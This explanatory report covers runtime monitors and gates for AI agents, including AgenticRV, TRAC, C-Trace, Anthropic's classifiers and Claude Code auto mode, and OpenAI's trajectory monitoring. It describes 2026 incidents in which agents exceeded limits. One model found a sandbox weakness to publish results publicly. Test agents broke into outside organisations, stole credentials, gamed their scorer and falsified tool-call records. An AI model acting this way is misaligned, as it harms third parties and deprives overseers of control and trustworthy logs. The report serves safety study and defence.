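The mechanism observes only one execution, so whether an execution breaks the rule must depend on that execution alone. This excludes the rule about matching loan applicants, which compares two runs. The mechanism also can't observe future steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so it must reject an unacceptable prefix even if later steps could correct it. It must make any rejection after finitely many steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

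One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it terminates the program if it tries to send anything in the second state. The rule can prevent leaks, but it also stops a program that reads a public price list and then sends a greeting. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the looser one it implies, but also forbids harmless executions and, in the extreme case, all executions.

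Not every safety property is enforceable, however. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A mechanism can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can block the login. It can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request". After three ticks without a delivery, the run still complies, but the mechanism can't prevent the fourth tick, which breaks the policy. The 30-day limit on invoices has the same problem. A monitor that can insert its own actions could order the payment on day 29, but it would then be spending the company's money and would also need the manager's approval.

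Basin and colleagues also require that an enforcement mechanism never stop a run that complies with the rule. A gate that refuses every payment prevents all unapproved payments but fails this requirement, because it also blocks approved ones.

### Four conditions for prevention

Ferrando proves that a gate keeps every completed effect within a safety rule under four conditions:

1. Every effect passes through a gate.
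2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the gate judges each request against what has actually happened.
3. The gate rejects every request whose effect would break the rule.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really stops the operation.

For the proof, let u be the sequence of effects completed so far and L the set of sequences that the rule allows. At the start, u is empty, and L contains the empty sequence. Suppose the agent then requests an effect x. If the gate blocks x, u doesn't change. If the gate releases x, the new sequence ux must be in L, because the gate rejects any effect that would take the sequence outside L, and rejection stops the effect. Either way, the sequence of completed effects is still in L, and the same argument applies to the next request. This covers every effect, since all of them pass through a gate.

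The conditions of the proof are hard to meet. AgenticRV can hold calls to tools that engineers have wrapped in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and requests that pass through its wrapper for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It can only observe a remote agent's status updates. If the invoice agent can also run code, it might contact the bank directly, and the order would bypass a gate on the payment tool.

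Simultaneous requests break the second condition. Suppose the account holds $20,000 and the agent orders two payments of $12,400 at the same moment. The gate checks each against the full balance and releases both, which overdraws the account by $4,800. Logging events in the right order doesn't prevent this. The gate has to finish checking and releasing one payment before it checks the other.

The third condition includes the labelling function. A gate that labels the manager's automatic reply as an approval will release the payment, no matter how well it is connected.

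### What the monitor has to see

A monitor rarely receives the whole history. In AgenticRV, engineers choose which events and fields each monitor gets, partly to keep confidential data away from it. Ferrando gives a condition for when the remaining information is enough:

if obs(h) = obs(h′), then b(h) = b(h′)

Here obs(h) is what the monitor receives from history h, and b(h) is the correct answer for that history. In words, any two histories that look the same to the monitor must have the same correct answer. Otherwise, the monitor gives both the same answer and gets one of them wrong. If the condition holds, each view has exactly one correct answer, so an exact monitor is possible in principle, though building one is a separate problem.

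Ferrando's test without the incident identifier violated this condition because approvals for different incidents looked the same. A gate can reject all cases it can't distinguish, but it will then also block legitimate reports.

A monitor can sometimes check a rule without seeing all the underlying data. To check that an approval came before a repair, it can use a yes or no from a trusted program that validates the manager's credentials and ties the approval to the right incident. But a monitor that checks where a report is going needs the destination, or at least a reliable classification of it. Engineers therefore have to recheck whether the monitor has enough information each time they add a rule or change what the monitor receives.

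### Attempts and effects

Ferrando's main example is an agent that responds to computer incidents. It collects diagnostics, obtains approval, saves a checkpoint, repairs the system and sends an external report. A repair needs an approval at most six monitor steps old and a checkpoint at most three.

Suppose the agent requests a repair without approval, the gate refuses, and the agent then follows the proper procedure:

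| Request | Gate | Completed effects | Audit rule "never request an unapproved repair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | blocked | none | violated |
| Validate approval | allowed | approval | violated |
| Save checkpoint | allowed | approval, checkpoint | violated |
| Repair | allowed | approval, checkpoint, repair | violated |

An auditor should keep the violation on record, because the agent did ask for an unapproved repair and might do so again where no gate checks its requests. But the refused request changed nothing in the system. If the gate blocked every request once the audit rule had been violated, it would also refuse the approved repair and everything after it. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour. It can be sensible if the company wants to end a task after any violation, but the later requests aren't necessarily unsafe. His alternative to resetting is a gate that judges only the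 current request against the history, which lets the agent recover.

Refused requests still count toward this gate's time limit on approvals, because Ferrando's monitor counts every request and every completed call as a step. If the agent gets approval and then asks four times for a repair without a checkpoint, it no longer has time to save one and ask again. Saving a checkpoint takes two more steps, so the next repair request comes seven steps after the approval, which is too late. A limit in minutes would avoid this, but the monitor would need timestamps.

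### Two monitors on one agent

Ferrando tested the incident-response rules with two monitors. A temporal monitor received yes-or-no facts about approvals, checkpoints and secrets, but not the text of reports. A report monitor received only each report's text and destination. It checked the destination against a list of permitted ones and searched the text for one marker of a secret key.

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests executed (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
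|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor let through a report to a forbidden destination and a report containing a secret mislabelled as harmless. The report monitor caught both, but it let through one repair without approval and another whose approval was too old. Each monitor could stop the other two unsafe requests, which were reports containing correctly labelled secrets. In two test sequences, the agent made a valid request after a refusal, and the gate allowed it.

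These tests are small and constructed. A script played seven fixed sequences containing 34 tool decisions, so no language model chose the actions, and Ferrando wrote the unsafe requests to match the rules. He also ran four scenarios in which a small Llama model chose the actions. The safe run finished, and in each of the other three the gate blocked the request it was meant to block. These results are good evidence that the parts work together, but they don't measure how often the gate would fail on a real agent.

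### Acting before the violation

A gate that acts only when the agent attempts a forbidden action sometimes leaves the agent with no way to comply. Under the knife rule in TextWorld, at the last permitted step a gate could refuse every action except a cut, but this doesn't help an agent that has nothing to cut. Alamdari and colleagues therefore built a version of TRAC that estimates the risk of a violation in advance.

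Before each action, it has the agent's model generate several possible continuations, three steps long, and runs the monitor on each. The share that ends in a violation is the estimated risk. If two of five continuations break the rule, the estimate is 40%. When the estimate reaches a threshold, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways:

- Resampling generates five candidate actions and takes the one with the fewest predicted violations.
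- Re-prompting adds the leftover formula to the prompt in plain English and tells the model to double-check that it complies.
- Substitution takes the action from another model. In the experiments this was the same language model with a prompt that contained only the rules and not the task.

The researchers ran each method 40 times per environment, on smaller versions of the delivery and science tasks and on the cooking game. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate without a significant drop in the agents' task scores. This is a modest result, because a company has to choose its intervention before it knows which one will work. The paper shows the sizes of the reductions only in bar charts. The researchers deliberately left out models so capable that they would rarely break the rules.

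Alamdari and colleagues don't report how many tokens or how much time their method uses. Five continuations of three steps would take 15 extra model calls before every action, or 900 over a run of 60 actions, plus labelling each imagined step. Five samples would also miss many possible violations. If the agent has a 10% chance of breaking the rule, all five continuations will look harmless 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

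The published algorithm does not guarantee prevention either, because it estimates risk from sampled actions, and the action the agent then takes may not be among them. The imagined steps contain no new outside input, so the forecast can't account for an email with a planted instruction that arrives at the next step. When TRAC intervenes, the algorithm releases the replacement action and only afterwards checks whether it broke the rule. Ferrando's proof excludes replacements because a gate would have to check the substituted action as well. For a payment without approval, a plain gate on the actual call is stricter than prediction and takes less compute. Prediction is more useful for rules about things the agent must do, where a reminder three steps early can still change the outcome.

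### One checker that blocks and logs

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, present C-Trace, a monitor for four principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law:

| Principle | What C-Trace blocks |
|---|---|
| Consent | Using personal data without an earlier consent, where the purpose requires one |
| Purpose limitation | Using it for a purpose that the company has not declared |
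| Data minimisation | Tool calls with more kinds of data than the purpose needs |
| Erasure | Disclosing a person's data after that person has asked for its deletion |

C-Trace sits between the agent and its tools. It labels each event with the kinds of personal data the event contains and the purposes it serves. It then forwards the event, removes the unnecessary data, or blocks the event. After removing data, it checks the event again, which TRAC does not do for its replacements.

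In one example, a customer tells a shopping assistant that they agreed to marketing yesterday, and the assistant tries to send a marketing email. C-Trace blocks the email because only the shop's own opt-in system can record consent. It records the blocked email in an audit trace, with the verdict and the rule the email broke, but leaves it out of the accepted trace, which it uses to judge later events. AgenticRV separates attempts from effects in the same way, although C-Trace's accepted trace isn't quite a list of effects, because a tool call can still fail after C-Trace has forwarded it.

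Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on shop, airline, medical and bank agents, with 400 attack dialogues each. They ran the agents on GPT-4o-mini and set them up not to refuse anything, so that the model's caution would not inflate the monitor's results. In one set of attacks on the shop agent, 96% of the dialogues led to a disclosure after an erasure request. Microsoft Presidio, which looks for personal data in one message at a time, prevented none of these disclosures, because the same disclosure would have been acceptable before the request. C-Trace with perfect labels stopped every violation in all four agents and blocked none of the 400 harmless dialogues.

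The consent result is weaker evidence about the use of history. The harmless dialogues were support requests, some with sensitive details the customer volunteered. Apparently none involved marketing emails sent after a real opt-in, so a plain ban on marketing emails might have worked just as well, as with the approval rules on AgentDojo.

With imperfect labels, C-Trace made both kinds of mistake. In one test, the researchers randomly removed some of the labels for kinds of data, and in another they added wrong ones. The table shows the worst result for any agent:

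| Error rate | Violations let through when labels are missing | Harmless dialogues blocked when labels are added |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

The purpose rule let nothing through at any error rate, but only because the test left the purpose labels intact.

When one checker does both jobs, the log contains the verdict the gate acted on, so nobody has to reconstruct it later. But a labelling error then affects both the gate and the log. If C-Trace doesn't recognise a date of birth, it forwards the call and records it as compliant. Kahani and colleagues wrote the same rules in two other languages so that an auditor can check the stored traces with independent software. The results matched on all 400 traces for one language and all 720 for the other. As with the four checkers on STAC, though, such agreement can't reveal a missing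 label, which an auditor can find only by labelling the original messages again.

### Delay, failure and false blocks

The rule checks themselves take hardly any time. C-Trace needs a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, not counting the labelling. Ferrando measured the cost of AgenticRV's machinery with dummy monitors that answer immediately:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Small LangGraph workflow without AgenticRV | 0.22 ms |
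| Same workflow with AgenticRV but no monitor | 0.92 ms |
| Same workflow with one monitor | 1.33 ms |
| Guarded tool call with no monitor | 0.30 ms |
| Guarded tool call with one monitor | 0.57 ms |
| Guarded tool call with eight monitors | 1.17 ms |

The sixfold slowdown adds about a millisecond to a workflow that does almost nothing, which is far less than the time a single call to a language model takes. These figures leave out network delays, simultaneous requests and the work of a real monitor. If a language model takes one second to label each event, a gate on all 200 steps of a run adds more than three minutes, while a gate on only five payments adds five seconds, provided the model can process the relevant history for each payment in one call.

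AgenticRV gives each monitor a deadline. A late verdict is recorded but can't change the decision, so the company has to choose in advance what happens to the call. A *fail-open* gate lets it through without a verdict, and a *fail-closed* gate blocks it. If each check had an independent 1% chance of timing out and each run made five payments, a fail-closed gate would interrupt about 5% of harmless runs because of timeouts alone. A fail-open gate would interrupt none of them, but it would let 1% of forbidden payments through unchecked, and more if an attacker slowed the monitor down, for instance with very long messages. Only the fail-closed gate satisfies the fourth condition of Ferrando's proof.

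A false block does more harm than a false alarm in an audit. When an auditor's program wrongly flags a run, somebody loses a few minutes reading it. C-Trace wrongly blocked 16% of the shop's ordinary dialogues, and at that rate a shop with 1,000 such dialogues a day would turn away 160 customers. If the gate instead passes doubtful calls to a person, those customers only have to wait, but somebody has to answer 160 questions a day.

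The choice can vary by action. Kahani and colleagues suggest considering fail-closed behaviour for high-risk kinds of data. Similarly, the invoice company could let the agent look up a supplier while the monitor is down but hold all payments until the monitor is back. This only works where the gate can hold the call.

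## Live checks combined with later review in practice

Anthropic and OpenAI handle too much traffic for people, or even large models, to examine every step as it happens. Their systems usually check all traffic with a method that needs little compute, then use a more compute-intensive one on whatever looks suspicious. People review only the small share that remains, often after the fact.

| System | What it checks | When | When a person steps in |
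|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (Anthropic) | Answers that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction | While the model writes | Not needed to block an answer |
| Hierarchical summarisation (Anthropic) | Many of one user's interactions together | Afterwards | After a summary rates the activity as harmful |
| Auto mode in Claude Code (Anthropic) | A coding agent's commands and other tool calls | Before each call | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
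| Trajectory monitor (OpenAI) | An internal agent's whole run so far | During the run | When the monitor pauses the session |

### Stopping an answer while the model writes it

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that its language model, Claude, generates from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic tested the first version on 10,000 synthetic *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

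That version classified requests and answers separately, but some harmful answers look innocent without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that classifies the two together. It starts with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers the model already calculates for each token it writes. The probe adds almost no computation, so it can run on all traffic. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and the system stops the answer if this score is high enough.

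The probe scores the text so far after every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers start with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% rating for that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the training error at each position t in proportion to exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens. If the score is −4 in the paragraph and 3 in the dangerous part, an error in the dangerous part counts about 1,100 times as much (e⁷), so the probe can rate the paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty. The averaging also keeps a single odd token from stopping an answer.

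In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic as a *shadow deployment*, which records verdicts without acting on them. Of every million queries, about 55,000 went on to the second classifier, and the system would have refused about 500.

Cunningham and colleagues report the 0.05% as a share of all traffic and don't say how many of the flagged queries were harmless. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* nevertheless presents it as the refusal rate for harmless queries, and as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. That comparison is also shaky, because the 0.38% comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations in which the difference from an unguarded model was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design themselves, it refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop is closer to a third. The saving in computation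 is much clearer, since the new system adds only about 1%.

Testers also spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the new system. In 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. Against the older design, testers had found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 attacks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The new system is therefore probably harder to break, but a single success is weak evidence.

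A flag raised partway through an answer blocks only the rest of it, and the user may already have read the beginning. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on recorded jailbreaks and counted an attack as stopped if the flag came at any point in the answer. They acknowledge that this may underestimate how many attacks succeed.

The classifiers block answers without human involvement. Anthropic suggests that staff could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them, using the live verdicts as a starting point for later review.

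### Misuse spread over many conversations

In October 2024, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A reviewer can't tell which from a single log.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes how Anthropic reviews computer use afterwards. A language model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The model then summarises hundreds of these together in one prompt, usually for one user at a time. It rates how harmful the overall pattern is and cites typical interactions. A reviewer reads this report first. If it seems to show misuse, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others,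 and Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not mention them. Apart from the activity of known testers, the most harmful thing it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

When staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, they rated 96% as accurate enough to judge harm and 98% as complete enough. At that rate, about 12 summaries in a report built from 300 interactions would be inaccurate. These errors hardly matter when detecting a click farm, whose pattern repeats hundreds of times, but one bad summary could hide a single harmful act. Sumers and colleagues also checked the ratings of whole usage patterns against reviewers' judgements but did not publish the error rates. Reviewers open the conversations only if the report suggests misuse, so they would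 probably also miss misuse that the report makes sound harmless.

### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally needed its user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Its auto mode, which became the default on several plans in August 2026, hands most of these decisions to a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions such as reading files and editing them inside the project go ahead unchecked. For the rest, a fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, and if it flags the action, the same model reconsiders it with step-by-step reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because they might lead the classifier to approve something dangerous, and the tools' output, because it might contain planted instructions.

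| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on 9 of 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission. The invoice company's crude labeller made the same kind of mistake when it treated the manager's automatic reply as permission.

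A blocked agent receives the refusal and usually looks for a safer approach, which makes false alarms tolerable. If false alarms are independent, a session with 200 calls has a 55% chance of at least one, but each normally requires only a retry. After repeated blocks, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is available.

An outside test produced much worse results on everyday maintenance tasks, such as cancelling a job, with instructions that were deliberately more or less specific. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier and that it wrongly allowed the other 64, or 70% of the dangerous actions it judged. The two tests measure different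 things, since Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions, but a company whose staff give vague instructions should not count on Anthropic's 17% miss rate.

Anthropic also used later review to assess the live check. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it had a model re-grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also exclude sessions that were not flagged.

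At Anthropic, auto mode stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. It also blocked commands that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When Codex requests to act outside its *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what it can reach, a second agent decides whether to approve the action in place of the user. OpenAI warns that this agent reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. Codex keeps the reviewing agent's transcripts by default, so a user can have them analysed before changing the rules.

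### Monitoring whole runs at OpenAI

Checking actions one by one was not enough for an OpenAI model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another run, it took steps that each looked acceptable but together got a login credential past a security scanner. OpenAI paused internal use of the model.

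Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that checks the whole run so far for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the run and decides whether the work may continue. If the user is away from their desk, the session stays paused until they return and review it.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by running the model again in a small set of environments where it had misbehaved before. OpenAI calls this a replay, although it did not feed old logs to the monitor. A rerun can show how the model reacts when a monitor interrupts it, which a replayed log can't. But the model didn't always attempt the same misbehavior again, so a run without incident doesn't prove that the safeguards worked.

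OpenAI reports that they caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before and that all the misses were of low severity, but it gives no error rates. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop, but did no damage because it timed out. Its effect may justify the "low severity" rating, but an auditor who records attempts as well as effects would probably rate it higher. OpenAI also says it has seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since, which is reassuring only to the extent that its monitoring would have detected one.

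In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its monitoring, which had focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement-learning runs, a form of training by trial and error. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes classifiers on the model's internal activations, much like Anthropic's probe, and automated investigators that track the model's reasoning and tool use in real time. The monitoring uses a lot of compute, but the figure in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* applies only to the work the system covers, not to everything OpenAI runs. Anthropic's 1% figure is for a much narrower check, on one class of dangerous content.

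### Simple rules that choose what a model reviews

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) measures what a company loses by reviewing only some actions. The logs come from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which agents sometimes cause harm. A set of rules selects the actions to review. Some rules match a single action, and others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judges each selected action together with the agent's recent history. One "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones flag the run.

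Claude also wrote the rules and the reviewer's instructions. It revised both over five rounds, and the researchers kept a revision only if it increased

J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C/C₀

where TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the benign firing rate, and C/C₀ is the token cost relative to the starting version. They then tested the result on tasks it had not been tuned on:

| Method | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
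|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Starting rules | 30 of 81 (37.0%) | 9 of 68 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules | 59 of 81 (72.8%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned version used 69% fewer tokens than a full review and found seven fewer harmful runs. It missed ten that the full review caught, so it must have caught three that the full review missed. In five of the ten, the selection rules skipped the decisive action. In the other five, Claude reviewed the right actions but judged them too mildly, which better selection would not fix.

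Some of the detections came from Anthropic's own filters, which occasionally rejected a review request, mostly when the log was malicious. The researchers counted each rejection as an alarm.

The lower false alarm rate is less certain than the saving in tokens, because the tuned version flagged 8 of 33 harmless runs (24.2%) on a separate validation set. If 10 in 1,000 runs were harmful, as in the earlier estimate for the AgentDojo rules, the test rates would give about 7 real alarms and 58 false ones, and the validation rate would give 240 false ones. The formula for J doesn't account for how rare harmful runs are, because it gives a percentage point of harmless runs the same weight as a percentage point of harmful ones.

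### What people watch and what they review

People get tired of alarms and approval requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test how closely people read the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

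Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Together, the testers and auto mode would have caught 943, six more than auto mode alone, so having a person answer every request would have added almost nothing. Developers might be more careful with their own code than paid testers in an artificial project, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may pay more attention to plans because there are fewer of them, but they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

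With experience, users stop approving every step. The Decoder reports from an Anthropic usage study of February 2026 that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they still watch some of the work and step in when something looks wrong. Auto mode may give them fewer natural openings to step in, since Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in that mode than under the old default.

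*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed the results. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that the developers aim for "efficient, not perfect" oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and all were experienced users, so the interviews are better evidence of what developers do than of how common each practice is.

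People also take shortcuts in later review. The developers found it difficult to review code that an agent had written, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests check the result but not the steps that led to it, just as the invoice company's books would balance even on the day its agent paid an invoice before approval.

Reviewers also have to choose which sessions to read. Sumers and colleagues consider human review of unflagged traffic impractical and a risk to users' privacy. But reviewing only flagged sessions can't show how many harmful ones the classifiers miss. Reviewers can estimate that number from a random sample of sessions, if the sample is large enough. If one session in 1,000 is harmful and unflagged, a reviewer who reads 500 random sessions has a 61% chance of finding none of them.

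## Security incidents of 2026 and how they were discovered

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that AI agents they were testing or training had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The table shows when each break-in began and when somebody noticed it. Anthropic has given only the month for its earliest incidents, so the table gives their detection delays as ranges.

| Incident | Began | Noticed by | Evidence | Delay |
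|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Activity on its own servers | at most 2 days |
| Same incident | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | Alert about OpenAI's own systems, then credentials that matched Hugging Face's records | 9 days |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | OpenAI, by 12 August | Review of old runs | at most 54 days |
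| Same incident | 19 June | Services Australia, 11 September | Email from OpenAI | 84 days |
| Anthropic models in three organisations | April (earliest) | Anthropic, 24 July | Review of 141,006 test runs | 85 to 114 days |
| Anthropic model in a fourth case | January | Anthropic, August or later | Transcripts that the first review had missed | at least 182 days |

The comparison leaves out a May test of Google's Gemini and a training run that OpenAI stopped after an event on 20 September, because the research did not cover them.

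Hugging Face is the only affected organisation known to have noticed a break-in on its own, and that incident led to the other discoveries. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to start searching its own logs two days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack.

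### Four warnings at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains that the agents ran without the usual cyber classifiers and without auto-review, because the company wanted to measure what the models could do at full strength. OpenAI did have monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down before acting, but they mainly covered internal coding work. Ordinary security software was watching the research network, however, and it raised alerts:

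| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | None described |
| 27 June | Alert about a scan of the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Alert after agents had overloaded an internal server | Staff found that agents had administrator access, rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
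| 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity | Staff stopped the test the same day |

The first three warnings came before the attack on Hugging Face, the earliest by more than six weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the report itself concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen it in May and other staff had traced an alert to it in June. Better detection would not have fixed this, because staff already had the information.

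The alert of 19 July concerned agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, which the report treats as separate from the chain of events behind the Hugging Face attack. It went off at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a company storage system.

Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events. The earliest dates from 9 July, two days before the agents entered its production systems, according to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline. These records showed what the attackers did but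 not which model was behind them.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The two companies had been separately investigating the same incident.

### Whether a live monitor could have stopped the attack

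A live monitor would have had enough information to raise an alarm before confidential data was first taken from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from the internet, so any successful connection was a violation. The first one after the server's repair came at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before the data was taken. On 10 July, about 19 hours before the theft, an agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the message board. Either violation could appear in a single agent's log, so detecting it did not require reconstructing the whole operation.

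OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is consistent with the timeline, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what had happened, and it does not report how often the monitor flags benign activity. OpenAI also ran its auto-review system on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

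Paging the security team might not have been enough either. On 27 June, staff received an alert, investigated it, found the right test and decided that it could continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also working on software that would end a test when nobody answers an alert.

### METR's investigation of the logs

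Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

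The researchers worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them follow a piece of work from one log to the next and see how the agents divided up their work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest. No single transcript contains that pattern.

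The logs also led to a different explanation of the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the program that scored them worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. A gate could block a connection to Hugging Face without information about the agents' goal, but people trying to prevent the next attack need that information.

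Some of the agents tampered with the evidence. They assumed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved a task, although OpenAI had not built such a check. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified tool calls, in which the command on record isn't the one that ran. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But METR can't rule out that it missed subtler cases.

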